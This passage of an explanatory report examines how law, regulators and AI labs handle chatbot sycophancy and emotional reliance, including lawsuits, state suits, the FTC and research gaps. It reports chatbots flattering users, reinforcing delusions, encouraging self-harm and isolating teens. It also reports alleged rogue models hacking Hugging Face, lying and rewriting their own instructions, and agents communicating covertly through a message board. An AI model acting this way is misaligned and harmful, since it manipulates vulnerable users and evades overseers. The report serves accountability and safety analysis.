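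Another part of the code may be more useful because it requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and its examples include risks to public mental health. This part sets no minimum number of deaths in a single incident, so a lab could treat widespread emotional reliance as a systemic risk without stretching any definition. But the lab makes that judgment first, and OpenAI's examples of manipulation are political. Meta declined to sign the code.

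The AI Act itself focuses more on individuals. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. These prohibitions can apply even if only one person is harmed. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative, which would be much easier with xAI's instructions for a jealous, codependent girlfriend than with a badly weighted reward signal.

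### What plaintiffs have to prove

American plaintiffs who sue over how a chatbot talks to users mostly rely on rules that courts developed for cars, drugs and advertising, so they don't need a law about AI.

In a claim of defective design, the plaintiff argues that a product was dangerous even though it was made as intended. A California jury can ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, given the safer designs available. For a chatbot, the safer design might be the same model trained with less weight on thumbs-up ratings. Knox and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for judging AI companions. The comparison suits relational harm because the plaintiff doesn't have to find a sentence the chatbot was forbidden to say.

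A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company knew and whom it told. OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, but few ordinary users read system cards. A plaintiff could argue that the company understood the risk and disclosed it mainly to specialists. The plaintiff would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference, and the research that Weidinger and colleagues cited gives reason to doubt that.

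A consumer deception claim depends more on what a company said about its product than on the product itself. If a lab tells the public that it tests its chatbot thoroughly for safety but has no test for a danger it knows about, a court may find the statement misleading. Such a claim is easier to bring than a wrongful death suit because it does not center on whether anyone died, but a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 avoids that problem for catastrophic risk by requiring large developers to publish their safety practices. No equivalent rule covers relational harm, so a company that publishes nothing about flattery may be legally safer than one that announces a goal and misses it.

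Companies have argued that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment and that software isn't legally a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered both arguments in a suit against Character.AI over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. She let the main claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech. The ruling was influential, but it established only that the family could try to prove its case. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

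### Raine and the coordinated cases in California

By November 2025, both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit by Adam Raine's parents, had given their accounts to the San Francisco court, which had not decided between them. In early 2026, California's courts combined several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding so that a single judge could handle their common questions.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on October 16 and expected them to join that proceeding, called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Its announcement does not mention *Raine*. The group's lawyers and their partners allege product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, wrongful death and deliberate encouragement of suicide, among other claims.

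One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations over three months and persuaded him that life was suffering. They say he had no history of mental illness. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Their lawyers say they are recovering.

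If the Habib family's account is accurate, the harm would have been hard for a content filter to catch, but it fits fairly naturally under design law. A philosophy student might want to discuss whether life is suffering, and a reviewer who saw only one reply would have little reason to block it. The family will have difficulty proving causation. They say the police found no family or emotional cause for his death, but ruling out other known causes doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

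Coordinating the lawsuits lets lawyers share documents and expert witnesses, which could reveal more about OpenAI's release decisions than the company has published. But each family must still prove what happened to its own relative, and any of them may settle before a jury decides.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona's attorney general is the only Democrat among the eight, and the rest are Republicans. The group is far smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in litigation against Meta in 2023.

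According to People's Daily's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which led users to trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging some people to hurt themselves or others. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Iowa is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges ChatGPT's marketing and design. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT isolated teenagers by encouraging them to share personal information and sometimes discouraging them from telling parents or friends. Neither SB 53 nor SB 243 mentions isolation.

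The same lawsuits also cover the hacking of Hugging Face. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that broke into other companies' systems, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states connect these subjects by claiming that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately while it undermined safety for profit.

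Combining the two kinds of harm makes legal sense because a statement about safety testing could be false in several ways at once, but it may help less in front of a judge. OpenAI acknowledges the July break-in but disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and strong evidence about one would do very little to prove the other. It would also be much easier for Idaho to identify a resident who received bad medical advice than one harmed by the prospect of civilizational collapse.

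OpenAI said publicly that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies that covered the whole industry rather than one company. In response to the hacking allegations, it said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. Neither the states' claims nor OpenAI's response is a ruling.

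Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The timing matters more for a court order to change the product than for penalties, which concern a company's past conduct and statements. The states answer that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, had reported the week before that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

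### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they made money from engagement, how they developed and approved characters, and how they tested for harm to children before and after release. The questions covered work that the labs had mostly left to product teams. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

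In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic, which was not among the seven companies in the 2025 inquiry, said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

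A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong. It is also unclear from the published accounts how much of the investigation concerns relational harm, since "safety incidents" could mean a model that hacked a system, a user in crisis or both. The FTC can investigate both kinds of incident together because it needs only a possible unfair or deceptive practice and doesn't have to decide first whether an incident was catastrophic.

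### Why consumer law reaches a persona

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The injury can be substantial because a practice does a small amount of harm to many people. Suppose flattery keeps 200,000 subscribers paying $20 a month for three months longer than they otherwise would have. They lose $12 million in total, which is an ordinary sum for a consumer case. SB 53 would ignore it, because the total is far below $1 billion and there was no single incident. (These numbers are invented.)

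Consumer law also applies to the product people buy, including the persona and memory that evaluators leave out of a capability test. The company itself can be the wrongdoer, so a case doesn't require a malicious user. A Model Spec or blog post can't stop a launch inside the lab, but it may become evidence of what the company told the public.

Emotional reliance is still hard to challenge as an unfair practice. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough to make a practice unfair, so the agency's lawyers would probably look for lost money or damage to health. A company could also argue that adults can avoid the injury by closing the app. That argument is persuasive if a user finds the chatbot mildly addictive, but weak if the chatbot has been confirming the user's delusion for weeks.

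Consumer law usually applies after people have been hurt, but a settlement can change what a company does next. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state. The attorneys general could seek similar terms from OpenAI, including a requirement that each model reach a minimum score on a test for sycophancy or emotional reliance before release. If OpenAI launched a model that failed, it would then have to explain why to a court as well as to its own staff.

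## Why these harms were left out, and whether they belong in the same program

Two groups of researchers have counted how often AI labs and academics wrote about harms like these, and both found very little. Their counts are rough and are a better guide to what people published than to how labs decided on releases.

### How large the gap was

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched technical reports and system cards from 2022 to 2025 covering seven model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. They looked for keywords on familiar topics such as hate speech and weapons, and for words such as "emotional", "addictive" and "dependence", then read each passage to check that the word had the relevant meaning. The labs had discussed discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and paid more attention to weapons and cybersecurity in the last two years. They wrote far less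 about addiction or deskilling (losing a skill by leaving the work to AI).

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognitive and mental health, which is 0.06% of the total and about 0.5% of the roughly 2,000 papers on AI safety. They found only two papers on addiction, one about suggesting breaks to users and one that warned of "digital heroin".

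The count depends heavily on the choice of words. The list does not include "sycophancy", "attachment", "companion" or "anthropomorphism", so it could easily miss a paper on why models flatter people. The team had too many conference papers to check by hand. Psychologists also tend to publish elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues, for example, published their experiments on flattery in *Science*. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard saw a similar pattern at a conference on fairness and accountability.

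The survey's list of lab documents doesn't name the GPT-4o system card, which has a section on emotional reliance. An entry labeled GPT-4.5 is dated May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out, so the researchers may have searched the GPT-4o card and mislabeled it. They describe their results as a baseline, not a complete census. They also counted any mention of a harm as "consideration", the lowest degree of inclusion, so a lab could have done well in the survey without testing for any of the harms.

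Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, and 1,178 of them were about safety or reliability. Across all 9,439 papers, only 4% of those from companies and 6% of those from universities dealt with risks in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion, or errors in medicine and finance. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones covered what the team called behavioral topics, which it found using words such as "sycophancy", "persuasive" and "addictive". None of these papers was about addiction or relationships with chatbots.

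Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their study, and their search terms did not include "loneliness" or "dependence", the main subjects of the trial that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025. They also found only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though content filtering was one of the two main parts of the labs' safety programs. Evidently, a lab can do a lot of work on a harm without publishing research about it. OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy or emotional reliance in April 2025 is better evidence of a gap.

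### Severity and the difficulty of measurement

Severity could explain why the capability frameworks left these harms out, since OpenAI meant its five criteria to select risks that could kill thousands of people. It doesn't fit the rest of OpenAI's safety program, which covered some harms that are not obviously worse than losing touch with one's family. By 2022, OpenAI was building filters for text that someone could use to annoy people. In 2024, it measured how reliably GPT-4o refused to identify a speaker by voice.

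Difficulty of measurement better explains some of the gap, since labs began with harms that a reviewer can recognize in a single message. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that researchers under pressure to publish prefer "low-hanging fruit", meaning problems for which they already have labeled data and can expect progress. But sycophancy was also easy to test for. Anthropic had a test for it in 2022, and Steven Adler put the cost of running one at less than $10. In 2025, OpenAI still had no such test in its release process.

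Emotional reliance is harder to measure than flattery. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, and it published results that October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Those tests used an AI model to grade the replies, and no lab had a model capable of that in 2020. The difficulty of measurement probably excuses several years of delay on emotional reliance, but hardly any on flattery.

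### Regulation and commercial incentives

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies prioritize risks that the law covers, because breaking the law can lead to fines or exclusion from a market. For example, US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, and at one time OpenAI's investigators were looking for child exploitation but not for users in distress. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists harmful manipulation among its risks, as the EU's code requires, but has no levels for scoring it.

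Legal pressure often doesn't explain the timing, though. Labs began publishing capability frameworks in 2023, two years before California passed a law requiring them. OpenAI also wasn't legally required to add its test for emotional reliance, since SB 243 doesn't mandate one. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents may have made the work more urgent, but OpenAI had announced that it was developing the benchmarks a few weeks before they sued.

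China may provide a better test of the explanation that regulation drives testing. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes interim Chinese rules for human-like AI services that call for "emotional boundaries" and for measures against overdependence and the replacement of social contact. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the rules' exact scope is unclear. If they cover general chatbots and the explanation is right, Alibaba and DeepSeek should start reporting results on dependence even if their American competitors do not.

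If commercial pressure explains the omission, labs should be slowest to act when making a chatbot safer would also make people use it less. OpenAI's release of the April 2025 update fits this well, because the company overruled its testers' doubts after seeing better ratings and more return visits. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that encouraging users to disengage reduces traffic directly. But OpenAI also made GPT-5 less validating, even though this made it somewhat less popular, so commercial pressure did not always determine the company's decisions.

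The figures from Strauss and colleagues also complicate the commercial explanation. Behavioral topics made up about 0.4% of the companies' papers and 0.45% of the universities', after adjusting for how many authors came from each institution. Universities don't sell chatbots, so if profit were the main reason for the gap, academics should have studied these topics much more often than companies did.

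There are two reasonable replies. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that industry has captured academic research, because companies have the computing power, hire away the talent and set the topics that others follow. Strauss and colleagues emphasize that academics can't see how people use commercial chatbots, since companies keep the conversation logs. Commercial incentives could therefore have indirectly reduced academic research on these harms, but that is harder to show than a company choosing the version that people use more.

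### Safety staff and the choices of adults

Strauss and colleagues also blame "x-risk" ideology, their term for a focus on unlikely events that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. On this view, people who came to AI safety because of such dangers would naturally overlook harms like a lonely person's reliance on a chatbot. The researchers infer this from the topics of papers and the field's intellectual history, without data on who worked at the labs.

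Some safety staff noticed the problem. Gretchen Krueger and Steven Adler worried about Replika's users in 2020, and researchers studied sycophancy partly because they feared that more powerful models would deceive people to win approval. The field's early definitions didn't exclude these harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, quotes an influential 2016 research agenda that describes the subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of real AI systems. A chatbot that flatters people because of a badly weighted reward signal fits that description.

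Staff backgrounds may have influenced how labs studied the problem more. Researchers trained in machine learning tested whether flattery made answers less accurate, and few would have known how to judge whether a user was becoming isolated. This could explain why the early tests were narrow, but not why OpenAI used none of them in its release process.

If labs left these harms out because they respect adults' choices, we would expect them to protect children and leave adults mostly alone. Some OpenAI staff argued for respecting adults' choices in the dispute over Replika, and the argument fits the company's recent positions. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on models' capabilities, and it separately supports a California bill, SB 1119, on protections for young people.

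In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version, which isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and finds the harms profitable. The teen version shows that OpenAI can set stricter limits, but not why it doesn't apply all of them to adults. A company that respected adults' choices might sell the same two products as one that wanted their money.

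However, OpenAI hasn't consistently deferred to adults' choices. In 2021 it barred developers from offering adult content to anyone, and adults can't switch off its current rule against undermining human relationships. ChatGPT's users also didn't choose the flattering update, which OpenAI released without announcing the change in advance. Respect for choice might be a reason to let people turn flattery on, but it doesn't justify failing to measure how much a model flatters people who never asked for it.

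It also matters which of a person's wishes a company respects. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what someone wants now and serving what they want to want. The man who stopped answering his brother wants to stay in and talk tonight, but he may also wish he spent fewer evenings this way. A chatbot that serves only the first wish doesn't fully respect his choices.

Commercial incentive and neglect are the explanations that best fit OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test. They are difficult to tell apart from the outside, because a company has no results to publish whether it preferred not to measure something or never got around to it.

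### The case for a separate program

The practical case for separating the two kinds of work is quite strong. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen needs to know biology, while someone who tests for emotional reliance needs to know how people become isolated and what helps them. The methods also conflict, because capability tests deliberately change the model's ordinary behavior, which a test of emotional reliance has to preserve.

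Biological harms are also harder to stop once they begin, because nobody can withdraw a pathogen that has spread, while a company can change a chatbot that is making people dependent. It therefore makes sense for a lab to require more certainty before release for biological risks and to rely more on monitoring for relational ones, provided that it actually monitors them.

Supporters of separation also worry that people responsible for preventing catastrophes will have less time for that work if they must also review every other harm. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that warnings can easily be missed even without the extra work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, recounts that an OpenAI team noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were communicating through an improvised message board, but didn't understand its significance.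 On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped.

Adding more blocking tests could also make each one easier to ignore. Suppose each test wrongly holds up 5% of safe launches (an invented figure) and the errors are independent. Three tests would needlessly delay about 14% of safe launches, and ten would delay about 40%. Managers who had grown used to waiving failed tests might then waive a failed biology test that they should have taken seriously.

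This is a good argument for limiting the number of blocking tests and making them accurate, but a weaker one for excluding sycophancy. A basic sycophancy test would use a trivial amount of computing power, whereas Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. The main constraint is staff attention, but a separate team could do most of the work.

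### The case for one program

The main technical argument for a single program is that the same training can cause several kinds of failure. When Williams and colleagues trained models to win simulated users' approval, one chatbot encouraged people's harmful wishes and another lied about failed bookings. A lab that assigned the first problem to a well-being team and the second to an alignment team might fix each separately and leave the reward signal unchanged. This is a much better argument for grouping relational harm with deception than with biological weapons, because training on user approval doesn't teach a model about pathogens.

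Ifländer and colleagues start from the person instead of the training method. They propose a category called affective safety, which covers risks that would not exist, or would take a fundamentally different form, if people did not have emotions. It includes three types of harm:

- **Affective self-alienation** occurs when long use of a system gradually changes what a person feels and cares about, until those feelings reflect the system's influence more than the person's own history.
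- **Fairness and bias harms** occur when a system repeatedly misreads the emotions of a particular group, for example by attributing anger to Black people.
- **Relational harms** include one-sided attachment to a chatbot, loss of the patience that human relationships require, and damage to other people in the user's life.

The last part of the third category adds a useful point to the debate over adult choice. The brother in the example never agreed to use a chatbot, but he no longer gets a reply. Adults may be entitled to risk their own happiness, but that doesn't fully answer the objection that someone else is also harmed.

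Self-alienation, if it happens, would also weaken the claim that relational harm is reversible. A person who has stopped caring about old friends may not experience this as a loss, and so may never complain or ask for help. But the idea is mostly a philosophical argument so far. Ifländer and colleagues support their wider case with research on more than 391,000 messages involving people who had bad experiences with chatbots, which found sycophancy in over 70% of the chatbots' messages. Because the researchers chose people who had already been harmed, this can't show how often flattery harms ordinary users.

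Ifländer and colleagues conclude that labs and regulators can't handle these harms by extending their existing frameworks, and need approaches designed specifically for them. They argue convincingly against relying on tests of single messages, and cite a review of 144 open safety datasets that found little coverage of emotional harm. But their conclusion is too strong if it means that a lab's current safety program can't include these harms. OpenAI has already added emotional reliance to its standard tests and runs simulated conversations, although it still needs ways to track effects over weeks.

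A distinct kind of harm doesn't necessarily need its own program. Hacking and biological weapons have almost nothing in common, but OpenAI covers both in one framework by giving each its own experts and thresholds. Affective safety would in some ways be a harder category to manage, because it includes video recommendations and software that reads job applicants' faces as well as chatbots. The paper's strongest points support specialized tests, which a lab could use within a shared release process.

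### Who does the work and who can stop a launch

Much of this disagreement combines two questions that a lab could answer separately: which team should study a harm, and whether that team's findings can delay a release. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Where the work sits | Findings can stop a launch | Findings cannot stop a launch by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the capability framework | Persuasion at OpenAI from 2023 to April 2025 | Research categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework, such as sandbagging |
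| Outside it | Google DeepMind's required thresholds for child safety | OpenAI's spot checks before the April 2025 update |

The arguments about expertise and dilution support a separate team of clinicians and researchers who study how people use chatbots over time, but they don't justify letting a product manager overrule that team because an A/B test looked good. Reversibility is a reason to set a less strict threshold for relational harm and sometimes to release a model while monitoring continues. Even so, a lab needs to decide in advance what result would be bad enough to stop a launch.

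Dividing the work also has a drawback. After OpenAI reportedly split its catastrophic-risk work among several teams, Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. But OpenAI says the leaders in each area all report to its head of safety. A relational-harm team could report to the same person, who would then see when one change in training had made a model both more flattering and more deceptive.

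OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards or halt a launch. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. OpenAI hasn't explained which models were involved or why, so the delays may have had nothing to do with relational harm.

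The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The members can't realistically read hundreds of conversations between lonely users and ChatGPT, but they could require a specialist team to report a few results, and could delay any model whose results fell below a minimum.

Whether OpenAI classifies relational harm as safety could also affect what its directors may consider. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on "safety and security" issues. OpenAI has not publicly defined that phrase. If it includes emotional reliance, directors deciding whether to release a model that makes people dependent can't count subscription revenue in favor of release,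 as they could if emotional reliance were only a product issue.
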